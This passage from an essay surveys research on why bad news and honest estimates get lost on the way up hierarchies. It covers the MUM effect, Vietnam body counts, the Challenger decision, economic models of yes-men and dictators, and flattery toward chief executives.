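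Honest mistakes can badly distort a single message, though. In experiments that the psychologist Frederic Bartlett published in 1920 and 1932, people passed stories and drawings along a chain. Eighteen people redrew an owl, each copying the previous sketch, and the last drawing was recognisably a cat. People passing on verbal material were often quite satisfied that they had kept everything important.

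The economist Oliver Williamson used Bartlett's results in 1967 to explain why firms cannot grow without limit. van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn (2015), in *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability*, set out his model. If a subordinate effectively carries out a fraction α of what his superior intends, then in an organisation with n levels the fraction that survives to the bottom is

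A = αⁿ⁻¹.

With α at 0.9 and seven levels, A is about 0.53. Some information is lost even when everyone shares the leader's aims, and conflicting aims make the loss worse. Williamson started from a lecture by another economist, Kenneth Boulding, who thought the heads of large, authoritarian organisations were likely to be "operating in purely imaginary worlds".

Williamson's model is useful here mainly as a warning against blaming yes-men whenever a leader is misinformed. Even honest subordinates can badly mislead a chief executive if a report passes through enough of them. But in his formula, errors can only accumulate. Robin Marris and Dennis Mueller objected in 1980 that effective monitoring could prevent this. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn reply that no copy can be more faithful than its original. They are right about a single chain of reports, but a manager who can inspect the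 factory doesn't have to rely on that chain alone.

All this was theory, and evidence from real companies came slowly. As late as 2015, Reitzig and Maciejovsky wrote in *Corporate Hierarchy and Vertical Information Flow Inside the Firm* that little was known about how corporate hierarchies affect managers' willingness to pass information upwards.

### What the remedies cost

Downs thought that leaders need more than one channel of information and some way to bypass intermediate levels of the hierarchy. Both look inefficient, because two offices do the same work or a senior person does a junior person's job, but they let the leader see how much the official channel distorts information.

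Parallel reporting channels cost money and take up the leader's attention. When two offices disagree, the leader has to work out which is right, though he hired them partly to avoid that work. A second channel is also worthless if the people in it fear the same patron as those in the first, as happened with Duke Ai's ministers and with China's statistics bureau in 1958.

A leader who bypasses his managers gets closer to the facts, but only at the few places he has time to visit. He also weakens the managers, because their staff learn that a decision isn't final until somebody has gone over their heads. A manager who worries about being bypassed may prefer to hire people too weak to threaten him. In a flatter organisation, reports pass through fewer hands, but each manager has less time to check them. An organisation with a hundred workers needs four levels if each manager supervises five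 people, but only three if each supervises ten.

Discounting reports seems easier, but it works only if the leader knows how much his officials exaggerate. *Inside Bureaucracy* (Downs, 1967), the book-length version of Downs's theory, treats discounting as routine for experienced officials. The minister who reads 177 could divide by 1.77 to recover the true figure of 100. But if each official added 5 per cent, a true 100 would reach him as 134, and he would cut it to 76. If each added 15 per cent, it would reach him as 231, and he would cut it to 131. Tan Zhenlin faced this problem with the Chinese harvest of 1958.

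Discounting is also unfair to honest people. If all six officials report 100 truthfully, the minister reads it as 56. Once they know about the discount, they have to exaggerate to be believed.

As another remedy, Tullock considered random, unannounced inspections of subordinates' work. Haeffele and Hobson say he thought these would discourage office politics and cost relatively little. But inspectors must be able to judge the work, so the method suits warehouse work better than forecasting. A RAND report on American defence budgeting proposed giving the military departments large but limited sums and more freedom to spend them, so that they would have less reason to distort what they told the centre.

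Leaders may not much want any of these remedies. Downs noted that an organisation is easier and cheaper to run when its members share the same goals, so it recruits people who do. He also thought that every top official has to do things that would embarrass him if they became public, and therefore values loyalty in his immediate subordinates. On this account, a leader who is neither vain nor careless may still surround himself with agreeable people because they are useful to him in other ways, and lose information as a side effect.

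### Ambition, kindness and embarrassment

William Read tested part of this theory in *Upward Communication in Industrial Hierarchies* (1962). He studied 52 pairs of managers, each a superior and his subordinate, in three large companies. Read compared how the two ranked the subordinate's work problems by difficulty. He took strong disagreement as a sign that the subordinate had told his superior little about his problems.

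The more a subordinate wanted promotion, the less accurately his superior tended to understand his problems. The link was weaker, but still present, when the subordinate trusted his superior. Read's findings fit Downs's climbers well, but they do not prove that ambition caused the silence. A manager who found his problems easy might also have been more hopeful of promotion, and disagreement between the two men about those problems could also mean that the superior had not been listening.

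Psychologists found that people hesitate to pass on bad news even when no promotion is at stake. In 1970 Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser named this the MUM effect, from "keeping Mum about Undesirable Messages". According to The Decision Lab's *The MUM Effect*, Rosen and Tesser wanted to rule out other explanations, such as an existing relationship between the messenger and the recipient, or an obvious reward or punishment for the messenger.

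In their experiment, some students heard that another participant, Glen, should phone home about good news, and others heard that the news was bad. Glen, who was working with the experimenters, then arrived. According to a short student summary by Vaswani (2014), all but one of the students gave him the message, though some did so only after he prompted them. They were less willing to say what kind of news it was when it was bad. Those who held this back left out the most important part of the message without lying. An engineer does much the same when he tells his manager that they should "talk about the schedule some time".

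Researchers have since found the effect in many settings. Dibble (2008), in *On the Hesitation to Share Bad News*, cites a study in which staff at an agency for disabled people took longer to tell applicants they had been refused help than to tell them they would receive it. Another study found that school principals hesitated to criticise underperforming teachers. The principals outranked the teachers, so fear of a superior cannot be the whole explanation.

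Psychologists have argued over whether messengers want to spare the recipient or themselves. Charles Bond and Evan Anderson tested this in 1987 by varying whether the recipient could see the messenger. People hesitated before telling a test-taker that he had failed if he could see them, but not if they were hidden. If they had simply hated to cause pain, they should have hesitated in both cases. Bond and Anderson concluded that the delay was largely a way of showing the recipient that the messenger took no pleasure in his failure.

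Dibble reasoned that people might treat friends differently from strangers, because they care more about a friend's feelings. In his first experiment, he timed how long people waited before giving a close friend or a stranger a high or low score on a phony test. They waited longer with low scores, but about as long for friends as for strangers. *Sharing Good and Bad News with Friends and Strangers* (2013), which reports a similar experiment with 165 pairs of women, also found the results more consistent with people protecting their own image.

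Another of Dibble's experiments, with 114 people, added a middling score. Messengers were slowest with low scores, faster with middling ones and fastest with high ones. Eagerness to share good news would not by itself explain why they were faster with middling scores than with low ones.

A later study suggested the opposite. Dibble (2017), in *It's More Than Self-Presentation*, asked students to imagine that they had glimpsed a close friend's exam mark and that the friend then asked about it in person, by text message or by email. Of the 360 students, he analysed the 309 who correctly remembered how the friend had asked. On a scale from 1 to 7, reluctance to share the mark averaged 5.44 when the friend had failed and 2.27 when the friend had passed, and the way the friend had asked made no difference.

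The students' reluctance was associated mainly with fear of distressing the friend. In a regression that included three fears, the standardised coefficient was 0.79 for causing distress and 0.12 for being blamed, while fear of being thought badly of had no significant effect. The result deserves some caution because people may report kinder motives than they act on. Dibble also notes that the friend already knew the messenger well and had only himself to blame for the mark.

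*Reluctance to transmit bad news when the recipient is unknown* (1979) describes an older experiment in which the messengers would never meet the recipients. The researchers left postcards on public transport in Paris, Madrid, London, Geneva and Frankfurt, as if somebody had lost them. When the message was important, more people sent on good news than bad, except in Madrid. There was no such difference for unimportant messages. People who post a stranger's card have little reason to worry about what the stranger will think of them, so concern for their image cannot fully explain the reluctance to pass on bad news.

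In most of the experiments, the bad news concerned the recipient's failure, and the recipient had no power over the messenger. A subordinate who has to report that his own project is late also has to worry about his boss's reaction and his own image, so the experiments probably understate how much he would like to keep quiet. They also suggest that even a manager who never punishes anyone will hear bad news late, because his staff may like him and not want to upset him. Email may help a little. Dibble cites an experiment by Stephanie Sussman and Lee Sproull in which people gave bad news more fully and with less distortion by email than face to face.

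The SNAFU principle, the best-known popular account of how bad news gets lost, is reasonable as a tendency, but the evidence does not support it as a law. Robert Shea and Robert Anton Wilson put it into their satirical trilogy *Illuminatus!* (1975), and Wilson repeated it for years under that name, which comes from soldiers' slang for "situation normal, all fouled up". It holds that accurate communication is possible only "in a non-punishing situation", which Wilson often shortened to a rule that people communicate only as equals. But Pavel Fitin kept sending Stalin accurate warnings under the threat of punishment, and the people who left the bad-news postcards unposted had no punishment to fear.

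### Counting the dead in Vietnam

In Vietnam, American commanders had no front line by which to judge whether they were winning. General William Westmoreland, who led American forces there from 1964 to 1968, pursued a strategy of attrition. He aimed to reach a "crossover point", at which the enemy would lose soldiers faster than it could replace them, so the army measured progress by counting enemy dead.

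The body count affected the careers of the officers who reported it. They often commanded a unit for only about six months, too short a time to show much else, and they could seldom go back over a battlefield to check the count. The total could include civilian dead, and two units could count the same bodies.

Douglas Kinnard, a retired general who had served in Vietnam, later sent a questionnaire to 173 army generals who had held senior posts in the war, and about two-thirds answered. He reported in *The War Managers* (1977) that 61 per cent said the body count was often inflated and only 2 per cent thought it a valid way to measure progress. They answered after the war had begun to go badly, so some may have remembered more scepticism than they had felt in 1967. But their answers were anonymous, and they had no obvious reason to invent a fault in reports that their own commands had passed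 on.

Tullock blamed flattery on the lack of an objective measure, but Vietnam shows that a number alone does not solve the problem. Officers reported the enemy losses on which their superiors judged them, and nobody else could easily check the figures. Exaggerated losses could also make a growing enemy army seem to be shrinking. For example, if the enemy recruited 8,000 soldiers in a month and lost 6,000, its army would grow by 2,000, but reports that inflated its losses by half, to 9,000, would show a decline of 1,000.

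In April 1967 Westmoreland told President Lyndon Johnson that his forces appeared to have reached the crossover point in most of South Vietnam. Johnson asked whether the enemy could also add divisions if the Americans did, and where it would end. He had other sources of information. CIA analysts argued that year that the enemy had far more fighters than the military's estimate of roughly 300,000. Westmoreland's deputy, Creighton Abrams, objected that a higher total would clash with the figure already given to the press. The final estimate left out the part-time militia who accounted for much of the difference.

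The answer to the first of the four questions is yes, but the answers to the other three are doubtful. Reports of enemy losses were false on a large scale, and they made the strategy look more successful than it was. But Johnson's question suggests that he doubted the war was nearly won, and he also had domestic reasons to avoid losing it. Better counts might have weakened Westmoreland's requests for more troops, but it is less clear that they would have brought the troops home.

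### The night before the Challenger launch

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after take-off on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Morton Thiokol, a company in Utah, had built its solid-fuel booster rockets in segments. At each joint, two rubber O-rings had to stop hot gas from escaping. The joint opened slightly as the rocket ignited, and the rubber had to spring into the gap within a fraction of a second. Cold rubber is stiffer and responds more slowly.

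Thiokol's engineers had seen damaged O-rings before. Roger Boisjoly warned in a memo in July 1985 that a failure could cost lives. When unusually cold weather was forecast for the launch, the engineers took their concerns to NASA in a teleconference on the evening of 27 January. The call linked Utah with the Kennedy Space Center in Florida and the Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama, which managed the boosters. The engineers recommended against launching if the O-rings were colder than 53°F (12°C). That was their temperature on a flight a year earlier, when gas had leaked past an O-ring and left the worst soot anyone had seen.

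NASA's booster managers challenged the recommendation. George Hardy said he was appalled by it but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Lawrence Mulloy asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April. Thiokol's people then left the line for about half an hour to talk among themselves. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson argued against launching until they saw that nobody was listening. A senior manager, Jerald Mason, told the head of engineering, Robert Lund, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Without asking the engineers for their votes, four managers decided to recommend the launch. When Thiokol came back on the line and a NASA manager asked whether anyone disagreed, nobody spoke.

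Allan McDonald, the company's senior representative in Florida, refused to sign the recommendation, so an executive in Utah signed it instead. McDonald kept arguing with the booster managers that night. Jesse Moore and Arnold Aldrich, the more senior officials who approved the launch, heard about none of this. The presidential commission on the accident, chaired by William Rogers, found that they did not know about the original advice against launching. It thought they would very probably have stopped the launch if they had known everything.

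Moore and Aldrich come close to a full case of yes-man psychosis. They depended on reports that left out the objection, believed that the boosters were ready, and acted on that belief. The last condition, that the facts would have changed their minds, rests on a judgement made after the explosion, when everyone had reason to say so. Mulloy and Hardy, by contrast, heard the bad news directly from the people who knew most about it, and disputed it.

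The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, found a much wider gap between engineers and managers. In his appendix to its report, working engineers' estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew ran as high as roughly 1 in 100, and management's as low as 1 in 100,000. At 1 in 100,000, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for nearly 300 years and expect to lose only one. Yet about 1 in 25 previous solid-fuel rocket flights had failed, and Feynman thought even special care would not bring the rate much below 1 in 100.

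Feynman suggested that NASA's managers might have exaggerated the shuttle's safety to keep money coming from Congress, or might have believed their own figure because they hardly communicated with their engineers. Small embellishments on the way up cannot account for the gap. To turn 1 in 100 into 1 in 100,000 in six steps, each level would have to cut the risk to less than a third of the figure it was given. It seems more likely that the managers' number did not begin as an engineer's estimate.

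In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), Diane Vaughan, a sociologist who spent years on NASA's records, argued that managers and engineers had gradually come to accept O-ring damage together, a process she called the "normalization of deviance". She rejected the idea that managers had knowingly gambled with the crew's lives. Engineers first found erosion on an O-ring after the shuttle's second flight, in 1981. They studied it, calculated that the ring could survive considerably worse erosion, and noted that a second ring sat behind it. The shuttle flew again and came back safely. The next case of damage then looked like something they already understood, and each safe return made the accepted amount of damage easier to defend.

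In Vaughan's account, nobody needed to lie or even keep quiet. Formal reviews covered the O-ring damage, and Thiokol's own engineers signed documents that called the risk acceptable. Vaughan thought NASA's structure then kept doubts from officials higher up, who saw shorter summaries that left them out. She thought the engineers' argument in the last teleconference was weak by the standards of NASA, which expected them to support a claim with numbers. Gas had also leaked past an O-ring on one of the warmest launches, at 75°F (24°C), which seemed to show that cold was not the cause.

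The engineers' charts support her on this point. They showed the flights with O-ring damage but left out the flights without it. The Rogers Commission later compared the two groups and found that four of the 21 launches at 61°F (16°C) or warmer had damaged O-rings, as did every colder launch. The people in the teleconference had access to this evidence but had not made the comparison. They had no reason to hide the evidence, least of all the engineers who wanted to stop the launch.

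The case that pressure drove the decision is much stronger for the last few hours. Thiokol's engineers did not regard a launch in such cold as normal, and they said so. The Rogers Commission concluded that Thiokol's management changed its position at Marshall's urging, against its engineers' views, to satisfy a major customer. Vaughan's account explains why the managers found the charts unconvincing better than it explains why they asked Lund to stop thinking like an engineer, or why they left the engineers out of the vote. After Boisjoly and McDonald testified, Thiokol moved them away from their work, though it restored McDonald's position when politicians and members of the commission protested.

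The two accounts therefore fit different parts of the story and call for different remedies. Protecting engineers who object might have changed what happened on 27 January, but it would have done little in the years before, when most of the engineers agreed that the shuttle could fly. In those years, NASA needed somebody outside the group who had not grown used to the damage. Its safety office could have served as one of Downs's parallel channels, but the Rogers Commission found that nobody had thought to invite the office's staff to the teleconference.

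## Economic models of yes-men and of the uninformed dictator

Gordon Tullock thought that supervisors who cannot measure their subordinates' work end up rewarding flattery and conformity. In 1993 the economist Canice Prendergast showed that this can happen even when the boss only wants the truth. Political economists have built related models of dictators, whose subjects have stronger reasons to keep quiet. In these models, a leader can lose a lot of information even when nobody is vain or stupid. The models are less useful for explaining why a leader would believe what he hears, because the people in them usually understand and allow for one another's incentives.

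### Why a sensible boss rewards agreement

*A Theory of "Yes Men"* (Prendergast, 1993) models subjective evaluation, in which a boss judges a worker by his own opinion because no objective measure of the work exists. The economist Robin Hanson describes the basic model in *Why Yes Men*, on Overcoming Bias. A boss needs to estimate some number, such as the best setting for part of a design. An employee can investigate, and the harder he works, the more accurate his estimate. The boss has a rougher estimate of his own. If nobody will ever learn the true number, the boss has little else to check the employee's estimate against, so he pays the employee more the closer the two estimates are.

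This is a reasonable rule. Both estimates scatter around the same true number, so a careful employee will on average land closer to the boss than a careless one. The trouble starts when the employee can find out what the boss thinks. Time spent on that may pay better than time spent on the problem, although it is useless to a boss who wants a good estimate. (Preference training, which adjusts a language model towards the answers people rate higher, raises a similar difficulty.)

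An example with invented numbers shows how large the effect can be. Suppose that before anyone investigates, every value seems equally likely. The employee's evidence, S, has an error variance (average squared error) of 1, and the boss's estimate, B, has an error variance of 4. The boss cuts the employee's pay in proportion to the squared gap between the report and B.

An employee who knows only S should report S, because it is also his best guess at B. The squared gap between his report and B will then average 1 + 4 = 5. If careless work had given his evidence an error variance of 4 instead of 1, the gap would average 8. The employee therefore gains from careful work, and the boss gets an honest report.

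Now suppose that over lunch the employee picks up a hint, H, about the boss's estimate, and that the hint has an error variance of 1. He has two clues to B. His own evidence differs from B with a variance of 5, because both he and the boss make errors, while the hint differs from it with a variance of only 1. The best guess weights each clue by one over its variance:

report = (S/5 + H) / (1/5 + 1) = (S/5 + H) / 1.2.

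If S is 10 and H is 4, he reports 5, although his own estimate is 9. He sensibly lowered that estimate from 10 when he heard the hint, because the boss's opinion is also evidence about the true number. He reports 5 instead of 9 only because of the way the boss pays him.

The hint also removes most of his reason to investigate carefully. Once he has it, the squared gap averages 0.83 if he is careful and 0.89 if he is not, a difference of about 0.06, compared with 3 without the hint.

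A boss who knows about the hint, and knows the formula, can try to work backwards. He multiplies the report by 6 and subtracts 5 times his own estimate, which gives

S + 5(H − B).

If his own estimate was 4, as the hint suggested, he gets 6 × 5 − 5 × 4 = 10, which is right. But if it was 5, he gets 5 instead of 10. His calculation multiplies any error in the hint by five, so the evidence he recovers has an error variance of 1 + 25 = 26 instead of 1.

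The boss can still combine the report with his own estimate. The table shows the error variance of his final estimate for hints of different quality, assuming he uses the report as well as possible. If he had never asked the employee, the variance would be 4.

| Error variance of the hint | Weight of the employee's own evidence in the report | Error variance of the boss's final estimate |
|---|---|---|
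| No hint | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| 20 | 0.80 | 1.44 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 2.40 |
| 1 | 0.17 | 3.47 |
| 0 (the boss announces his view) | 0.00 | 4.00 |

A boss who doesn't suspect flattery takes the report for honest evidence with an error variance of 1 and gives it four times the weight of his own view. If his own estimate is 4 and the report is 5, he settles on 4.8. The shrewd boss who works backwards also ends up at 4.8, and the two always agree in this model. An honest report of 10 would have taken either of them to 8.8. But the trusting boss thinks his estimate has an error variance of 0.8, when it is really 3.47. The reports also usually fall close to his own opinion, which seems to confirm it. Both men lose the same information to flattery, but only the shrewd boss knows it, so he might still order another test.

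### What a firm can do about it

Prendergast concluded that a firm may do better to give up incentive pay to keep its workers honest. In the illustration, an employee on a fixed salary has no reason to slant his report towards the hint, but also no reason to investigate. The inefficiencies in Prendergast's model arise even when workers do not mind risk, whereas economists often explain weak incentive pay by workers' dislike of an uncertain income.

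The same desire to conform is also likely to make firms centralise decisions. A boss might understandably stop delegating or consulting if the answers mostly repeat his own opinion. In the illustration, though, he takes over the decision because people with better evidence have stopped sharing it with him.

Prendergast and Topel (1993), in *Favoritism in Organizations*, consider supervisors who overrate the workers they like. They argue that firms respond by making pay depend less on performance, attaching wages to jobs, and handing out rewards through bureaucratic procedures that everyone knows to be inefficient. Headquarters could check the supervisors' ratings instead, but if it compares them with its own impressions, supervisors have a reason to guess those impressions and can become yes-men themselves.

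Other economists think firms can escape the problem. *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts* (Ewerhart and Schmitz, 2000) shows that the best possible contract gets the worker both to make an effort and to report truthfully, with no trade-off between the two. Ewerhart and Schmitz call these integrity contracts. Prendergast's trade-off therefore depends on which contracts a firm can write. The result is less reassuring when a chief executive has never considered the problem and promotes the people he finds sensible.

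In *Comment on Canice Prendergast's A Theory of 'Yes Men'*, published in a free-market economics journal, Block (2001) argues that the real problem is in government. A firm that relies on yes-men loses money and tends to go bankrupt, while governments get little or no such correction. This seems right as a long-run tendency, and it agrees with Tullock. But profits measure the whole firm over a year or more, so they seldom show whether a particular engineer's estimate was good. A firm with one excellent product can survive a lot of bad advice about the others.

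It is uncertain how common any of this is. Prendergast (1999), in *The Provision of Incentives in Firms*, admitted that economists had done little to test their claims about workers' incentives. One reader of Hanson's post questioned whether yes-men were a widespread problem, since disagreeing with management was more fashionable in his workplaces. He suspected that technical staff did so partly to look cleverer than their bosses.

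Kim and Ryu's *Yes-Men and No-Men* models subordinates who contradict their boss for the sake of reputation. A subordinate has a good reason to follow an instruction that contradicts his own evidence, because the instruction also contains information. But when no one else knows how accurate his evidence is, he may defy the boss to make others think he is able. A boss who takes defiance as a sign of talent will therefore get some defiance from people with nothing to add.

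### Why real bosses announce their views

Hanson admires Prendergast's paper but thinks it misses something obvious about yes-men. In the model, a boss should hide his opinion until the last possible moment, as Han Feizi advised rulers to hide their wishes. He should also stop employees from conferring, if he can do so without losing the benefits of teamwork, because he may be judging each employee by how well that employee's answer matches the others'. But real bosses with yes-men usually make their views plain and encourage their staff to talk to one another. In the last row of the table, that makes the staff useless as a source of information.

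Hanson suggests two explanations. A boss may need to signal dominance by showing that he has his subordinates' full cooperation. Or he may have a boss of his own, who may conclude that he is a fool if his opinion differs greatly from his staff's, so he makes sure that the staff know what to think. Because openly demanding agreement would make him look incompetent, he claims to want independent opinions while quietly punishing people who have them.

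The superior could probably find this out easily. But the superior may have hired or promoted the manager, and exposing him would reflect badly on both of them. Hanson extends the argument to chief executives, who have to impress investors, customers and suppliers. Those people in turn want others to think well of a firm they have tied themselves to.

Hanson offers no data for either explanation, and the history of dictators counts somewhat against the second. Mao had no superior to impress in 1958, yet he attacked cautious planners in front of the party and made clear what he wanted to hear, which dominance explains better. Another possibility is that many bosses think they already know the answer and just want their staff to carry out a decision, which gives them every reason to say what they think.

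In the model in Rusinowska and Vergopoulos's *Ingratiation and Favoritism in Organizations* (2016), the manager first announces her opinion on an issue, and the worker then chooses how hard to work and what opinion to report. She tends to like him more the closer his stated opinion is to hers, and she rates his work more generously as a result. Her rating affects his pay. The firm also observes the work and cuts the manager's pay if her rating differs from what it saw.

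The worker's best reply is a compromise. If W is his real opinion and M is the manager's, he reports

(aM + bW) / (a + b),

where a grows with the influence of the manager's rating on his pay and shrinks as the firm penalises favouritism more heavily. The other weight, b, grows with the effort he puts into his work. Suppose that opinions run from 0 to 1, that his is 0.9 and hers 0.3, and that a is 1 and b is 2. He will say 0.7.

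A worker may keep part of his own view even after the boss has announced hers, if lying has some downside for him. In Prendergast's model lying has no downside, so an announcement wipes out the employee's evidence entirely. Rusinowska and Vergopoulos also find that workers who ingratiate themselves put in less effort, but this follows from their assumption that flattery and hard work each make the other more burdensome. The firm always pays more in total wages than it should.

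In a laboratory experiment by Robin and colleagues, workers could revise their stated opinions before a manager saw them. Many moved their opinions closer to the manager's, and those who had performed badly tended to revise more. This is roughly what one would expect if workers use flattery as a substitute for good work. It also suggests that a boss who rewards agreement may favour his weaker staff.

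### What a crowd tells a dictator

A dictator has to worry about the opinions of millions of people as well as those of his staff. Wintrobe (1998), in *The Dictator's Dilemma*, argued that he cannot use force or bribery to find out whether his people worship him sincerely or because he commands it. The more they fear him, the less willing they are to say anything that might displease him, so he knows less about what they think and has more reason to feel insecure. Wintrobe acknowledged that Xenophon's Hiero had made much the same complaint.

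Wintrobe's own example is the Roman emperor Nero, who was most proud of his lyre playing. Greek cities that held musical contests began sending him every lyre prize. He received their delegates before anyone else and invited them to dinner, where some begged him to sing and applauded wildly. Nero announced that only the Greeks were worthy of his efforts, because they really listened. If this story from the biographer Suetonius is true, Nero made the mistake that Hiero avoided by rewarding praise and then treating it as evidence of how well he played.

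The economist Timur Kuran calls what the Greeks were doing preference falsification, which means publicly expressing a view one does not hold for fear of the consequences of stating one's real view. In *Is There Really a Dictator's Dilemma?*, Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues (2024) suggest a simple model in which people find lying about their opinions unpleasant, some more than others, but are punished for telling the truth. People lie when the punishment is worse than the unpleasantness, so a harsher regime hears more praise from people who dislike it.

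Their opening example is the last public speech of Nicolae Ceauşescu, the communist ruler of Romania. In August 1968, tens of thousands of people in a Bucharest square had cheered him as he denounced the Soviet-led invasion of Czechoslovakia. In December 1989 he spoke from a balcony in the same square to condemn unrest in the city of Timişoara, and a crowd that party officials had hastily gathered jeered him. The film of the event shows his shock, and four days later he and his wife were dead.

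Gehlbach and colleagues conclude that he was apparently unaware of his unpopularity. The film is good evidence that he did not expect the crowd to jeer, but weaker evidence that he thought Romanians loved him, since a man who knows that people hate him can still be shocked when they dare to shout it. He certainly knew about Timişoara. The film doesn't show what his advisers had told him, so we can't tell from it whether yes-men misled him or he misread the crowds by himself.

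### When the dilemma disappears

Wintrobe's conclusion does not necessarily follow from his premise, because a frightening police force hides discontent from the dictator but also makes it easier to crush. Gehlbach, Luo, Anton Shirikov and Dmitriy Vorobyev built a model to work out which effect is stronger.

In the model, a ruler is either popular or unpopular, and neither he nor the opposition knows which. Both start by thinking that he is popular with probability p. Then both see how the public behaves. If the ruler is popular, people always express support. If he is unpopular, they express it anyway with probability q, which rises with repression. After seeing public support, the ruler and the opposition both believe that he is popular with probability

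p / (p + (1 − p)q).

If p is 0.4, public support raises the probability to 0.87 when q is 0.1. When q is 0.8, the probability rises only to 0.45, so the ruler learns hardly anything from public support.

Next, the ruler decides whether to mobilise his security forces. Mobilising is costly, but less so in a more repressive state, which already pays its police. The opposition sees what he does and decides whether to challenge him, which is also costly. He loses power only if he has not mobilised, the opposition challenges him, and he really is unpopular.

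Suppose that power is worth 1 to whoever holds it and that the opposition gives up 0.3 to mount a challenge. The opposition will then challenge an unmobilised ruler only if it thinks the chance that he is unpopular is above 0.3. The table shows three invented regimes after the public has expressed support.

| Probability q that people feign support | Probability that the ruler is popular | Cost of mobilising | What happens |
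|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.87 | 0.9 | He does not mobilise and nobody challenges him |
| 0.4 | 0.63 | 0.5 | He does not mobilise, the opposition challenges him, and he falls if he is unpopular |
| 0.8 | 0.45 | 0.2 | He mobilises and survives, perhaps at needless expense |

The mildest ruler has no dilemma. There is still a 13 per cent chance that he is unpopular, but the opposition finds the public support as convincing as he does and stays at home. The dilemma also disappears when people openly express discontent, because then everyone knows that he is unpopular and the ruler mobilises at once. The dilemma therefore depends partly on what his opponents believe, since being wrong about his popularity does him no harm as long as they make the same mistake.

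The harshest ruler distrusts the cheering and calls out the police, because he loses little by doing so. The ruler in between is in the most danger. He would lose more by calling out the police, so he gambles that the support is genuine, while the opposition gambles that it is not. In this example he loses power 37.5 per cent of the time. Gehlbach and colleagues place Ceauşescu among the rulers who lost such a gamble.

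Managed elections can help such a ruler. He can choose which opposition candidates may run and where observers may go, so that a popular ruler always wins and an unpopular one sometimes loses. A victory is then some evidence that he is popular. He does best by rigging the result as often as he can while a victory still deters the opposition. In the middle regime of the table, an unpopular ruler should win about 71 per cent of the time. After a victory, both sides think the chance that he is popular is 0.7, which is just enough to deter a challenge, and his overall chance of survival rises from 63 to 89 per cent. If he loses the vote, he falls, as Augusto Pinochet did after Chile's plebiscite.

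A ruler with this tool may choose more repression rather than less. Without elections, he has a reason to keep repression just below the level at which the opposition stops finding public support credible. Above that level, in the example, an unmobilised ruler's chance of survival drops suddenly from 100 to 70 per cent. Elections remove that drop, so he can frighten people more and still persuade the opposition that he may be popular. The 2024 paper found that repression could rise or fall, depending on how easily the ruler can build a repressive state. The journal version, *Is there really a dictator's dilemma?* (2025), stresses the possibility that it rises.

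The model describes mass discontent and does not directly address advisers' reports. The ruler and the opposition see the same public behaviour, and he has no ministers or secret police to tell him anything more. One could reuse the formula for an adviser, with q as the chance that he praises a bad plan, but little else would apply, because a ruler can question an adviser, compare him with others and dismiss him.

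Nobody in the model deceives himself either. The ruler knows how often frightened people feign support and discounts their cheers by the right amount. When he fails to mobilise, he knows the risk he is taking. On the four questions, he is much closer to Hiero than to Nero, because he has bad information and no better source but believes no more than the evidence supports.

### Loyal ministers and able ones

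A ruler can also lose information through the people he appoints, even if they never lie to him. An able minister serves him better but may be better placed to overthrow him. Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin studied this trade-off between loyalty and competence in their paper *Dictators and Their Viziers*. The political scientist Scott Gehlbach, who also worked on the election model, credits them with the first model of the trade-off in autocracies. He has since worked with Zhaotian Luo and Spencer Pantoja on a related theory in which a dictator's right-hand man can try to replace him in a coup.

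The choice between an able minister and a mediocre one is harder for a dictator than for most leaders, because a dictator who falls may lose his life. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an able minister is worth 100 to a ruler who stays in power, a mediocre one is worth 60, and the mediocre one has a 5 per cent chance of removing him. If a leader who falls simply goes home, with a payoff of zero, he should prefer the able minister unless that minister's chance of removing him is above 43 per cent. If he would lose his life, counted as a loss of 400, he should switch to the mediocre minister once that chance passes about 13 per cent. A dictator may therefore know that his ministers are second-rate and still be right, from his own point of view, to keep them.

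In *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (2013), a Moscow Times column, one of the viziers paper's two authors called its model a "toy model". He compared it to the simplified atoms of school physics, which give a rough idea of how things work but are often useless for precise estimates. He still thought it suited recent events perfectly. That judgement is generous, because observers can rarely tell from a weak minister's appointment whether the ruler feared a coup, misjudged the man or owed somebody a favour.

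Loyalty, incompetence and flattery are also separate, despite the column's title. A loyal minister may tell a ruler that his plan is terrible, and a brilliant one may praise it to protect himself. In the earlier illustration, a flatterer with excellent evidence left the boss with an error variance of 3.47. The boss would learn more from an honest but mediocre employee, whose evidence had an error variance of 9 but would leave him with 2.77.

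Weak ministers may also flatter the ruler who picks them. A minister who could not get such a good job anywhere else has a lot to lose by annoying him. If the mediocre employee also picks up the lunchtime hint and shades his report to match it, the boss's error variance is 3.91, compared with 4 if he had asked nobody.

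## Flattery and fear around chief executives, 2000s and 2010s

A company's board can dismiss its chief executive, its share price falls when investors lose confidence, and it eventually closes if it keeps losing money. Walter Block argued on similar grounds that yes-men are mainly a problem for governments. Boards looked like a weaker safeguard after Enron, an American energy company that had hidden its debts, collapsed in 2001. The management scholar Ithai Stern said in an interview for *Mirror, mirror* (Henretty, 2012) that he began studying flattery at that time, when people were asking where the boards had been.

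### How managers get onto boards

Outside directors are supposed to watch a company's managers on behalf of its shareholders. At large American companies, most outside directors are senior managers elsewhere, and boards often ask existing members to suggest new ones. Westphal and Stern (2006), in *The Other Pathway to the Boardroom*, tested whether managers could win these board seats by flattering their own chief executives.

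Westphal and Stern surveyed senior managers at 350 large and mid-sized American companies and used the answers of 1,012 of them. Thirteen questions covered compliments, agreement and favours. The chief executives answered similar questions about 416 of the managers, and the two accounts agreed closely. Westphal and Stern then followed the managers for two years to see who joined a board.

Among managers with no outside board seat, one who over a year challenged the chief executive once less, complimented him twice more and did him one more favour was 64 per cent more likely to join a board on which the chief executive sat. About 9 per cent of possible pairings of manager and board led to an appointment, so this would raise the average chance to about 15 per cent. Flattery had no significant effect at companies where the chief executive had no connections. If flatterers had simply been more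 able or likeable than other managers, they should have done better there too.

Some of what the survey counted as flattery may have been sincere agreement. Four of the 13 questions asked how often the manager disagreed with the chief executive or criticised his strategy, so a manager who thought the strategy was good would have scored as a flatterer on all four. This hardly matters for the boards, because managers who deferred to their own chief executive also tended to defer to the one at the company whose board they joined (the correlation was 0.42).

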